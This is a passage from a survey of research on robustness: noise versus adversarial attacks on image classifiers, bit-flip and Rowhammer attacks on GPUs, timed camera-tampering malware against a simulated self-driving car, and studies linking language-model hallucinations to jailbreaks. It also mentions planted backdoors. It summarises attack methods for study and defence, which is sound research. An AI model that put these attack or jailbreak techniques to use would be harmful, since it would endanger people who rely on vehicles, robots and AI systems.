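Ford and colleagues tested classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the classifier misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts a picture in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. In a separate test of distances from noisy copies, five models came close to the theorem's limit.

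The match is looser for single pictures. An ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda photograph as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. Another attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. For a CIFAR-10 picture, Ford and colleagues report a prediction of 0.081 and an error found at 0.159. But the formula gives 0.11 for their stated noise error rate of 0.21%, so one of the published figures is probably a misprint.

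They also compared noise training with adversarial training. In noise training, developers add random noise to the training pictures. In adversarial training, developers search for the small change to each picture that most increases the classifier's error, then train on the altered picture with its correct label. On average, each method improved robustness to both noise and attacks, though noise training helped more against noise and adversarial training helped more against attacks.

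Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective against attacks, and none of them helped against Gaussian noise either. Testing with noise is therefore an easy way to catch some bad defences.

Ford and colleagues found one clear exception, an adversarially trained classifier for handwritten digits. It resisted small attacks, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise was 78%, compared with 97% for an ordinary classifier. It appears to have learned to turn every pixel black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. Ford and colleagues explain that this model violates their assumption that the boundary is roughly flat. The link between weakness to noise and weakness to attacks on clean pictures is therefore common among classifiers but not mathematically necessary.

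### Why passing a noise test proves little

The argument from noise errors to adversarial examples doesn't work well in reverse, because a classifier that makes few errors in noise can still be easy to attack. In the linear example, cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million would only roughly double the distance to the nearest error, from 0.23 to 0.48, which could still leave the classifier open to an attack that nobody could see.

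Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, studied this direction. For a flat boundary at distance ε, and random changes drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around the picture, they proved that the probability of an error is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

Random noise can be modelled as moving a picture to a random point in a ball centred on it. If the boundary between classes is flat, the ball's radius is five times the picture's distance to that boundary, and the picture has 3,072 numbers, the chance that the noise moves the picture across the boundary is less than one in 10²⁷.

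Random noise caused more errors in real classifiers than a flat boundary would allow, but still few. Sutton and colleagues fooled ResNet-50, a widely used network, on 94% of the ImageNet pictures they attacked. They then tried 2,000 random changes per picture, each up to ten times as large as the successful attack. The network misclassified only 2.5% of the vulnerable pictures even once.

This is compatible with the findings of Ford and colleagues, because both papers describe a boundary that lies close to the picture in a few directions. Errors under random noise are good evidence that an attack will work, but their absence is very weak evidence that an attack will fail. An engineer who tests a drone's image classifier only with random noise could approve one that almost any competent attacker can fool.

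Some weaknesses can also escape more sophisticated tests. Goldwasser and colleagues used cryptography in 2022 to show that a model can test as normal and still contain a deliberately planted weakness. If only a secret signal triggers the weakness, it may never cause a reliability failure that would reveal it.

### Two experiments that seemed to refute the link

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), Laugros, Caplier and Ospici concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained versions of ResNet-18 to sort photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They trained one version on ten common corruptions, including noise, blur, rotation and loss of contrast, and four others on adversarial examples. Their robustness score is accuracy on altered pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones, so a score of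 1 means that the alteration does not reduce accuracy.

Training on the ten corruptions raised the average corruption score from 0.85 to 0.97, but the score against a simple white-box attack, in which the attacker uses the network's weights, stayed at 0.02. Adversarial training raised that attack score to between 0.41 and 0.62 and left the average corruption score at 0.84 or 0.85. This looks like strong evidence that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated.

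The scores for individual corruptions tell a different story. These are the scores for the network that trained on PGD attacks:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Brightness change | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Shifted picture | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Loss of contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Adversarial training helped a lot against noise and blur, as Ford and colleagues would predict, but it hurt performance elsewhere, and the gains and losses cancelled out in the average. If the two weaknesses were independent, none of these scores should have changed much.

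The average also depends on which corruptions an experimenter includes. Laugros and colleagues included only one kind of noise and one kind of blur, because they found that training on one kind of noise also protects against other kinds, and likewise for blur. Noise and blur therefore made up two of their ten corruptions, compared with eight of the fifteen in the CIFAR-10 test that Ford and colleagues used. In that test, adversarial training raised the average accuracy from 76% to 81%. An engineer would want a mix that matches the conditions the system will meet.

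Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, reported results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 39.2% of the corrupted pictures correctly, compared with 29.1% for one with adversarial training. Fog and loss of contrast caused especially large drops.

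Part of this loss has little to do with corruption, because adversarial training also reduced accuracy on clean pictures, from 75.2% to 60.5%. By the measure Laugros and colleagues used, the ordinary network kept about 52% of its clean accuracy on corrupted pictures and the adversarially trained one kept about 48%. This difference is much smaller, but it still gives no sign of an overall benefit. The choice of files may also matter, because Rusak and colleagues used the benchmark's published pictures, which are compressed. Ford and colleagues had found that compression alone could reduce one network's accuracy on very noisy pictures from 57% to 10%.

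Rusak and colleagues had better results with noise training. Training with a carefully tuned amount of noise raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%. Some of the gain came from the noisy images in ImageNet-C, but accuracy on the other corruptions rose too, from 42.3% to 47.1%. Noise training also helped a little against attacks, raising accuracy under a very weak attack from 18.1% to 28.1%.

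Laugros and colleagues saw no such benefit when they trained on corruptions, but their attacks could change each pixel by five to fifty times as much. If corruption training moves the nearest errors only slightly further away, the improvement will show up under weak attacks but not under strong ones. The formula of Ford and colleagues predicts such a small shift, since even a large drop in noise errors adds only a little to the distance to the nearest errors.

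### Why training against noise can make fog worse

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Any picture can be broken down into coarse patterns (low frequencies), such as the gradual shading of a sky, and fine patterns (high frequencies), such as the texture of grass. Random noise has a much larger share of its energy in fine patterns than natural pictures do, and blur mostly removes fine patterns. Fog and loss of contrast mainly alter coarse patterns.

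Classifiers can use both coarse and fine patterns in a picture. Yin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet pictures from which they had removed the coarse patterns, leaving detail that was nearly invisible to people. It still classified more than half of them correctly. Another network exceeded 30% accuracy on pictures that looked like simple blobs of colour. Training on noisy pictures makes a classifier depend more on coarse patterns, because noise makes the fine ones unreliable. The classifier becomes less sensitive to noise but more sensitive to fog.

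The accuracies on CIFAR-10 pictures follow this pattern:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Loss of contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

AutoAugment is a training method that alters the pictures in varied ways. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes so that it had no unfair advantage in the test.

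They also tested the explanation more directly by adding noise limited to certain frequencies. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the networks trained on noise or adversarial examples when the added noise contained only the coarsest patterns, but it did far worse than those networks when the noise contained only fine patterns.

Robustness to noise and robustness to fog are antagonistic under these two kinds of training, in the sense used for the locked door. But the conflict isn't inevitable, because AutoAugment improved both.

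The same data can suggest that adversarial training helps or hurts against corruptions, depending on how the results are averaged. In the table, the network's average accuracy was higher after adversarial training. Yin and colleagues also calculated a common benchmark score, which divides a network's error rate on each corruption by that of the ordinary network, then averages the ratios. By this score, adversarial training made the network 8% worse. It raised the error rate in fog from 10% to 27%, and such a large ratio outweighs several moderate improvements.

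The frequency explanation has limits. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog and trained a network on it. This should have helped if frequency were the full explanation, but accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Attacks aren't confined to one frequency range either. After adversarial training, the attacks that still succeeded used mostly coarse patterns, so filtering out fine detail won't stop a determined attacker. More recently, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cited large-scale evaluations that contradict several similar explanations, which attribute robustness to a network's preference for certain features.

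Both sides of the dispute can be right, because the theorem applies to Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel independently and has the same strength in every direction. Fog changes neighbouring pixels together and moves the whole picture a long way in a particular direction. Moving the nearest errors slightly further away in all directions protects against small attacks and Gaussian noise, but may do nothing about an error that lies far away in the direction of fog. Ford and colleagues reported this problem in their own tests, where adversarial training reduced accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 86% to 55%.

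The method behind adversarial training may still be useful against weather. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that natural variation, such as a change in lighting, falls outside the small changes that adversarial training usually considers. It proposes a model that generates realistic variations of a picture, so developers can train the classifier on difficult lighting instead of difficult pixel changes. Developers would then fix weaknesses to attacks and weather in similar ways, but would have to fix each one separately.

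### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent comparison supports a one-way link between noise and attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, evaluated 229 networks with 13 training methods on seven collections of pictures. They measured accuracy under attack and also the probability that a correct answer stays correct under random noise. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

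| Training | Clean pictures | Mild noise | Heavy noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Adversarial training protected the network against noise better than noise training did, and noise training gave no protection against the strongest attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have little practical need for separate methods to improve robustness to random noise.

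But the noise columns cover only pictures that the network classified correctly without noise, and adversarial training reduces the number of those pictures. Multiplying by the accuracy on clean pictures gives the share of all pictures that a network gets right in noise. In mild noise, the share is about 93% for the ordinary network and 84% after adversarial training. In heavy noise, the shares are 45% and 80%. An operator whose cameras produce only mild noise and who doesn't expect attacks would be better off with ordinary training.

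The suggestion also doesn't extend to other corruptions. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer, a more modern type of network, further on either blurred or noisy pictures. Despite the title, the experiment involved no attacks. Training on heavy blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 65% to 75% but made almost no difference to accuracy on noisy ones. Training on noise likewise had almost no effect on accuracy on blurred pictures.

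This result fits poorly with the frequency explanation, because noise training improved accuracy on several kinds of blur in the experiments by Yin and colleagues. The difference may come from the type of network or from the small amount of extra training, which used only 10,000 pictures. Either way, a fix for noise did not carry over to blur here, so we can't assume that a fix for attacks will work in all bad weather.

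Larger models still have these problems. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on nine ordinary kinds of image editing, such as compression and changes of brightness, and found that the models were generally not robust. Other developers use these models as components in their own systems, so a weakness in one model can affect many products.

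Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are similarly dependent on the component that processes the image. According to *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), they remain vulnerable to many image-based attacks regardless of which language model they contain. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that natural corruptions harm these models most when they move, distort or resample the picture. The theorem about Gaussian noise barely applies to such changes, because even a slight shift can alter thousands of pixels in a coordinated way.

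Robot-control models turn camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot, so a mistake about an image can cause a wrong movement. In the experiments of *When Alignment Fails* (2025), a simulated robot failed every task when an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to mislead the model, was on its arm. Random noise also caused failures, in 48% of cases for Gaussian noise, 85% for salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white dots) and 83% for speckle noise.

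The robot was thus vulnerable to both accidents and attacks, but this doesn't establish that the same weakness causes both failures. A patch changes a small area drastically, whereas noise changes pixels all over the picture. An experimenter testing the link that Ford and colleagues described would need to compare noise with small attacks spread over the whole image, and measure the size of each.

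Changes in lighting and background seem to affect robot-control models differently from adversarial patches. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that these models were brittle under many ordinary disturbances but coped relatively well with new lighting and backgrounds. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) used the same variations to test a defence that checks where the robot appears to be in the model's internal representation of the image. The defence still located the robot accurately under new lighting or against a new background. Adversarial patches shifted the apparent location substantially, so the defence could tell an attack from a harmless change of scene.

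This is some evidence that patches and lighting disturb the model through different mechanisms. It is also useful in practice, because a robot that can recognise an attack doesn't have to stop whenever the lighting changes. But an attacker who knows about the defence might design a patch that leaves the robot's apparent location unchanged.

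## Experiments that put faults and attacks into vehicles, drones and chips

In fault injection, engineers disturb a system from within, by changing a number in its memory or a sensor reading on its way to the software, and observe what happens. Noise and adversarial examples, by contrast, reach a classifier through its input. Fault injection is useful for studying shared causes because an experimenter can inject the same type of fault either at random or as an attacker would choose it.

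### One bit in a network's memory

A computer stores each weight of a neural network as a row of bits. Radiation, voltage noise and ageing occasionally flip a bit. Attackers can flip bits too, most often with Rowhammer, in which one program disturbs another program's memory cells on the same machine.

The damage depends on which bit flips. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) give the example of a weight of 0.15625 stored in the usual 32-bit format, which works like scientific notation. Flipping a bit in the middle of the fraction changes the weight to 0.15625828, a difference too small to matter. Flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to about 5 × 10³⁷, which is so large that it dominates everything the network computes from it.

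Hong and colleagues examined 19 image classifiers and estimated that 40–50% of the weights contain a bit that can cut accuracy by more than a tenth if it flips. If each of these weights has only one such bit out of 32, then roughly one in every 64 to 80 random, accidental flips does that much harm.

Many networks now store their weights in 8 bits, so flipping one bit can move a weight by at most 128 steps on a scale of 256. Storing weights this way reduced the share of vulnerable weights in a small classifier for handwritten digits from 49% to zero. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) found that 100 random flips in an 8-bit ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point. *DeepHammer* (2020) reported the same tolerance in another 8-bit network.

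Rakin and colleagues searched for the most harmful bits and needed only 13 flips to reduce the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%. The network has 93 million bits, so a random flip has about a one in seven million chance of hitting one of those 13. Other combinations would presumably work too, so an accidental disaster is somewhat more likely than this suggests, but still very unlikely. Storing weights in 8 bits therefore protects very well against accidents but only modestly against attacks, because it raises the number of flips an attacker needs from one to about a dozen.

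A bit flip caused by radiation is physically identical to one caused by an attacker. The attacker's flip is orders of magnitude more likely to cause harm, because the attacker chooses which bit to flip, while accidental flips hit bits at random.

### The same flips on real graphics cards

The early studies mostly simulated the flips. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced them in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics card that people use to run neural networks. They found eight cells that would flip and tested four of them on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. These are the results for ResNet-50:

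| Where the flip landed in the weight | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Top bit of the exponent (two cells) | 80.26% | 0.08% and 0.02% |
| Fraction (two cells) | 80.26% | 80.24% for both |

Each figure is the worst result of 50 attempts, with a different weight placed on the faulty cell each time. For one of the two harmful cells, the networks had already lost more than 99% of their accuracy, on average, after eight attempts.

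Even an attacker who can't control where bit flips land has an advantage over radiation, because the attacker can cause random flips far faster. Hong and colleagues simulated an attack that flipped bits at random in the memory of a program running a 32-bit classifier. The attack cut accuracy by more than a tenth in an average of 15.6 of 25 runs across 12 sets of memory chips.

More recent work shows that an attack can succeed even when it selects bits very crudely. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, studied six image and speech classifiers and four language models. Quantized networks like these store most weights in about 8 bits but keep a few numbers at higher precision. In ResNet-18, one random flip among the ordinary weights typically left accuracy unchanged, while one among the high-precision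 numbers typically lowered it by 75 percentage points. When flips could land anywhere among the high-precision numbers, the median number needed to reduce a model to guessing was at most 24 for each of the ten models.

In some of the classifiers, the ordinary weights hold up to 99.8% of the bits, so only about one accidental flip in 500 would land among the sensitive numbers. Failures from accidents and attacks therefore both arise in one small, identifiable part of the network. Stronger protection for that part would probably help against both and add little overhead, because it is so small. Engineers who analyze only accidents could easily miss it, since random flips do almost no damage on average.

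### A repair designed for accidents

The standard protection against flipped bits is error-correcting memory, which stores a few extra bits with each block of data. The version on these graphics cards corrects one flip per block and detects two, but three can go undetected. *GPUHammer* found that error correction would stop its attack but slow machine-learning programs by 3–10%. NVIDIA recommended error correction as the main defence.

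That changed about a year later, when Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of NVIDIA card with error correction off, compared with 16 in the earlier work. In the regions they tested, 387 blocks had two flips and two blocks had three.

It is worth asking whether the attackers had found some clever way to put two flips in one block. The numbers suggest they hadn't. On the worst card, about 94,000 flips fell among 16.8 million blocks. If each flip had landed at random, the expected number of blocks with two flips would be

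94,000² / (2 × 16,800,000) ≈ 263

and the experiment found 306. Error correction relies on flips being rare, because a thousandfold drop in the flip rate makes double flips a million times rarer. An attacker who raises the rate brings them back just as steeply, without aiming at all.

With error correction switched on, the A6000 had an average of one uncorrectable error per hour. Each one forces a reset, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system, so an attacker could keep the card out of service for up to a quarter of the time. Error correction turned most of the corrupted data into downtime, the same trade-off as in the drone that lands whenever it loses its signal. It did not give full protection, because the *GPUThor* experiments also used uncorrected bit flips to gain control of the machine.

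Error correction is still worth having because it handles ordinary accidental bit flips and makes attacks much harder. But its success against accidental flips did not show how well it would work against flips caused deliberately.

### Finding the dangerous moment on the road

A driving system contains much more than a neural network, and most faults in it do not change how the car moves. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in simulation with NVIDIA's driving software and Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu. They flipped bits in the graphics processor during 2,400 runs of NVIDIA's software. Only 1.9% of the flips changed a command to the throttle, brakes or steering, and none endangered anyone. The software calculates new commands many times a second, compares several sensors and smooths its outputs, so a single wrong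 value usually disappears before the car can respond.

The same random flips made the software crash or hang in 7.35% of cases, which Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle. The flips were therefore quite effective at causing reliability failures but useless for finding safety failures.

To find the safety failures, they defined a margin

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is positive before it and zero or negative after it. In one of their examples, another car changes lanes in front of the simulated car on a motorway and cuts the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashes. With the original 20 metres, the software would have had a much better chance to brake.

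Each simulated drive had 2,400 scenes, and any of 41 kinds of fault could occur in each scene, giving 98,400 possible faults per drive. The researchers estimated that simulating them all would have taken 615 days, so they built a Bayesian network that predicts how the car would move if a particular fault occurred, and used it to search three drives with Apollo.

The search took less than four hours and picked out 561 faults. When the researchers simulated these, 460 caused a hazard, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. The hazards were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 scenes, and 95% of them were accidents involving a pedestrian. About 5,000 random injections had produced no hazards.

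Selection doesn't explain all of this contrast. If 460 of the 295,200 possible faults on the three drives were hazardous, 5,000 random draws from the same list should have found about eight. But the random tests drew partly from other lists. They included the bit flips, which the software mostly masked, and many ran on NVIDIA's system, which the Bayesian search didn't cover. The search also started from severe faults, such as full throttle or a pedestrian vanishing from the car's map. A fair estimate of the advantage of selection would use the same system and the same faults for both methods.

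### From critical faults to an attacker

A year later, many of the same researchers used the same safety margin to model an attack in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020). The simulated attacker could alter the pictures from one of the car's cameras so that a pedestrian or vehicle seemed to move out of the way or vanish. The attacker used a small neural network to predict how far the margin would fall and to decide when to begin.

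| What the attacker chose | Runs | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: random target, moment and duration | 131 | 0 |
| The target, with random timing | 568 | 29 (5.1%) |
| The target and the timing | 568 | 299 (52.6%) |

The second and third rows make the best comparison, because they use the same driving scenarios, while the fully random attacks took place in a different one. Good timing alone made the attack about ten times as dangerous. ("Crash" here includes any run in which the margin fell below four metres, because the simulator couldn't handle shorter distances. Some of these might have been near misses on a real road.)

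Apollo's object detector sometimes loses sight of a pedestrian or vehicle for several frames without any interference. The attack's altered pictures hid objects for no longer than the 99th percentile of these natural lapses. Causing a crash with a pedestrian this way took a median of 14 frames, or about one second of video. A natural lapse of the same length is usually harmless because it seldom coincides with a pedestrian stepping into the road at a dangerous distance from the vehicle.

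### Are the same situations dangerous in both cases?

In both studies, the cars were especially vulnerable around pedestrians. In the 2019 study, many critical faults occurred just as the car first detected a pedestrian or started to brake. In the 2020 study, attacks that made a pedestrian vanish or seem to move away caused crashes in 83–84% of runs, compared with 17–32% when the target was a vehicle.

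Jha and colleagues attribute the 2020 result to how Apollo combined its sensors. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected vehicles at greater distances than pedestrians. Only the camera detected a distant pedestrian, and this disagreement between the sensors delayed adding the pedestrian to the car's map of its surroundings. A lidar system that recognised pedestrians earlier would plausibly help against both camera faults and tampered images. It is probably the best candidate in these experiments for a single repair that improves both safety and security.

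The evidence for an overlap is still indirect. Neither study attacked the car in the 68 critical scenes, which would have been the obvious test. The two used different versions of Apollo and different simulators, with only a handful of scenarios. Both also used the measure δ, so their methods were bound to favour moments when the car had little room to stop and almost any disturbance was dangerous, whatever its cause. A longer following distance is therefore a useful repair for both faults and attacks, but it helps because of how braking works and doesn't establish a common weakness in the software.

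Current systems may also behave differently from Apollo. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, describes a shift towards cameras as the main or only sensors, and towards networks that turn images directly into driving commands. Apollo masked many faults because its separate modules and several kinds of sensors could correct each other. A car that relies on cameras has fewer independent ways to detect that one image is wrong.

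### Faulty sensors and false readings

Drones and mobile robots face the same problem when a sensor reports the wrong position, whether the sensor is faulty or somebody is spoofing it (feeding it a convincing false signal). Like Apollo, many of these machines combine their readings with a Kalman filter, which predicts where something should be and then corrects the prediction a little with each new measurement.

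Kalman filters usually assume that measurement errors are random and average out to zero. Suppose a drone's position readings are each off by about 3 metres in random directions. The average of 36 independent readings is off by about 3/√36 = 0.5 metres. If every reading is off by 3 metres to the east, the average is still off by 3 metres. A Kalman filter is more complicated than an average, but it also fails to remove this kind of constant error.

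The attack on Apollo exploited this. It kept shifting an object's apparent position in the same direction, but by no more than one standard deviation of the detector's normal error. No single error was unusually large, so an alarm that checks only for large errors would have missed the attack.

However, some accidental faults have the same pattern. A camera knocked slightly out of line also gives errors in one direction, day after day. The important distinction for the filter is whether errors cancel out or accumulate, and both accidents and attacks can cause errors that accumulate. A detector that looks for accumulating errors, for instance by comparing the satellite position with data from a camera and motion sensors, could in principle catch both.

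An alarm that triggers when the error passes a threshold would be less dependable against an attacker than against a crooked camera, because an attacker who knows the threshold can keep the error just below it. Lowering the threshold makes this harder but also produces more false alarms from ordinary noise, which are reliability failures for a drone that lands at every alarm.

Recovery has a similar limit. NVIDIA's driving software resisted some injected faults better than Apollo because a separate neural network looked for drivable space, so the car could stay safe even if the main detector misclassified an obstacle. This is a sound defence against a fault in the detector, but it would be weaker against an attacker who alters the camera image if both networks receive that image. A backup has to be independent of whichever part of the system is disturbed, and attackers can choose which part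 to disturb.

According to Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, industry has relatively mature methods for detecting and limiting satellite spoofing and attacks on lidar and radar, but heavy reliance on vision has created new weaknesses. They propose scoring defences on speed, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and resource use. None of these scores measures how a defence handles an ordinary sensor fault, so a high total wouldn't show whether one detector can handle both attacks and faults.

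### What an injected fault cannot tell about frequency

Fault injection begins after something has already gone wrong. It estimates the chance of harm given a fault, and this is only one factor in the rate at which harm occurs:

rate of harm = rate of the fault × P(harm | fault)

Hejase, Kurt and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Risk Significant Automotive Scenarios Under Hardware Failures*, simulated a car whose brakes could drop to 50% or 25% of the requested force. Their method traces the sequences of events that lead to a collision and calculates the probability of each. To do this, it needs the rates at which the brakes fail, which come from component data or, where there is none, from expert opinion. If the supplied rate is ten times too high, the calculated probabilities will also be wrong.

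The share of memory bits that flip typically ranges from 10⁻¹² in error-corrected data-centre memory to 10⁻⁵ in systems exposed to radiation, according to *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026). A language model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each would average about 0.13 flipped bits at the lowest rate and more than a million at the highest.

They injected random flips into language models across this whole range and beyond. At low rates, the faulty answers to mathematics problems were mostly fluent but contained bad reasoning. At high rates, the models produced gibberish. The fluent errors would be more dangerous, because users could easily mistake them for ordinary hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models also make on undamaged hardware. But at the lowest rate, most runs would contain no flips, so many of the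 bad answers there may have been ordinary mistakes.

The level at which an experimenter injects a fault also affects how long the experiment takes and how closely it follows a real fault. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) distinguishes faults in the network's weights and internal values, in the processor's instructions, and in its registers and other components. Injecting faults into components shows how a hardware error spreads to the instructions and the network, but it is slower than changing a weight directly, which skips the stages at which many real faults disappear. The "full throttle" faults in the driving study also skip most of these stages, and the study doesn't establish how often a real hardware fault would produce one.

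For attacks, the missing factor includes every step the attacker must complete first. The 2020 driving experiment assumed that the attacker had studied the car's source code, gained access to its live camera feed and installed the malware. Its crash rate of 52.6% applies only after the attacker has done all three.

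## Experiments on the internal mechanisms behind language-model failures

Fault injection damages a network to see what goes wrong. Researchers use a similar method to explain failures in undamaged language models. They switch off part of a model, or change the numbers that part passes on, and check which failures become more or less common.

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its hallucinations, or confident false statements, are reliability failures, and a jailbreak that gets past its training to refuse harmful requests causes a security failure. If both failures depend on the same part of the model, developers might be able to fix them together. (In the studies below, "safety" often means only refusal.)

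### Switching parts off

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a few dozen layers, which contain attention heads and neurons. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. If the prompt is "Barack Obama was born in the city of", some heads bring information about Obama to the last word, where the model predicts the next token. A neuron responds to a pattern in the numbers and outputs a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how strongly it responds. The heads and neurons add their outputs to a running total, called the residual stream, which the model uses to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

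In ablation, a researcher sets the output of a head or neuron to zero. In activation patching, the researcher replaces the output with one recorded while the model was processing a different prompt. Both are interventions, and they say more about causes than a correlation does. Suppose a head is very active whenever a model refuses. It may produce the refusal, or it may only register that the topic is weapons while other heads decide what to do. Switching it off separates the two cases. (Correlations between benchmark scores have the same weakness, since a bigger model may do better on two tests for unrelated reasons.)

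An intervention also needs a control, because removing almost anything from a network does some damage. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined how ten models decide whether to answer a question or say that they can't. In each model, the study found that certain attention heads and blocks of neurons, typically about 5% of the total, influenced the decision. Some pushed the model towards answering, and others, mostly in later layers, towards abstaining.

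One experiment measured how well each model's leaning toward answering separated answerable from unanswerable questions, with 0.5 being guessing and 1 being perfect. Removing the parts that promoted answering lowered this score by 0.17 on average. Removing the same number of random parts lowered it by 0.07, so a little under half of the drop could have come from removing that many parts, regardless of which ones.

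In the same ablation, removing the parts that promoted answering surprisingly made the models answer *more* often. 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% flipped the other way. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts also help the models tell the two kinds of question apart. A component's label therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing that component.

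### Do hallucinations and jailbreaks follow the same mathematics?

*From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct argument for a shared mechanism. It describes both hallucinations and jailbreaks as optimisation problems, in which somebody adjusts the model's input to minimise a quantity called the loss.

For a jailbreak, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response. It falls to zero as the response becomes certain. For a hallucination, they use the model's attention. Let A_t be the share of attention that goes to one chosen token t, and A_j the share that goes to another token j. The loss is

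L = −log A_t + λ Σ log A_j

where the sum runs over all tokens except t. Making L small concentrates attention on t, and λ sets how strongly the loss also rewards removing attention from everything else.

They then state two propositions:

- *Similar loss convergence:* the two losses approach the same value if the scores of all other responses and the attention to all other tokens become negligible, and λ shrinks to zero.
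- *Gradient consistency:* if λ is large, the gradients of the two losses (the directions of change that alter them fastest) have the same dominant part, so a change that promotes one failure tends to promote the other.

One proposition needs λ near zero and the other needs it much larger than one, so they don't describe the same hallucination loss.

The first proposition has a more basic problem. Its proof sets the difference between the two losses to zero, works out what relation between attention and output scores this would require, and concludes that the losses converge. That assumes the result. The stated conditions don't guarantee it either. Suppose the model has 32,000 possible tokens, the harmful one has a score of 10 and all the others have scores near zero. Then

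p = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 31,999) ≈ 0.41

and the jailbreak loss is about 0.9, while the hallucination loss is close to zero. The two agree if the harmful token's score also grows without limit, because then both are zero. But a loss for recognising cats and a loss for predicting chess moves also both reach zero when training goes perfectly, and nobody would conclude that the two tasks share a mechanism.

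The second proposition depends on a term that describes how the attention shares respond to a change in the input. By the rules of calculus, some version of this term appears in the gradient of any loss that depends on attention, including a loss for giving the correct answer. The two gradients also contain different versions of it, because the jailbreak gradient multiplies each token's term by the content the token passes on and the hallucination gradient does not. The proof still rewrites both gradients using one shared term, which the proposition defines with that factor included.

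Jin and colleagues also compared the gradients in two small vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, using 50 commonsense questions with the image input switched off. The gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity above 0.93, where 1 means identical. However, they did not compare these results with an unrelated loss, which might have scored just as high. For hallucination, the experiment pushed attention towards a fixed position but didn't check whether the model then said anything false.

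### Remedies that worked on both

Their tests of remedies are better evidence, because they measured actual wrong answers and actual jailbreaks. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 on one set of visual questions and one kind of attack:

| Remedy | Designed to reduce | Correct answers | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.6% | 82.2% |
| OPERA | Hallucinations | 42.8% | 34.8% |
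| VCD | Hallucinations | 35.6% | 30.6% |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| AdaShield-Static | Jailbreaks | 30.2% | 27.8% |

All four remedies helped with both problems. The pattern was the same in MiniGPT-4, with a second set of questions and with a second attack. This supports the claim that the same remedy can help with both problems in these models, though it could help with each for a different reason.

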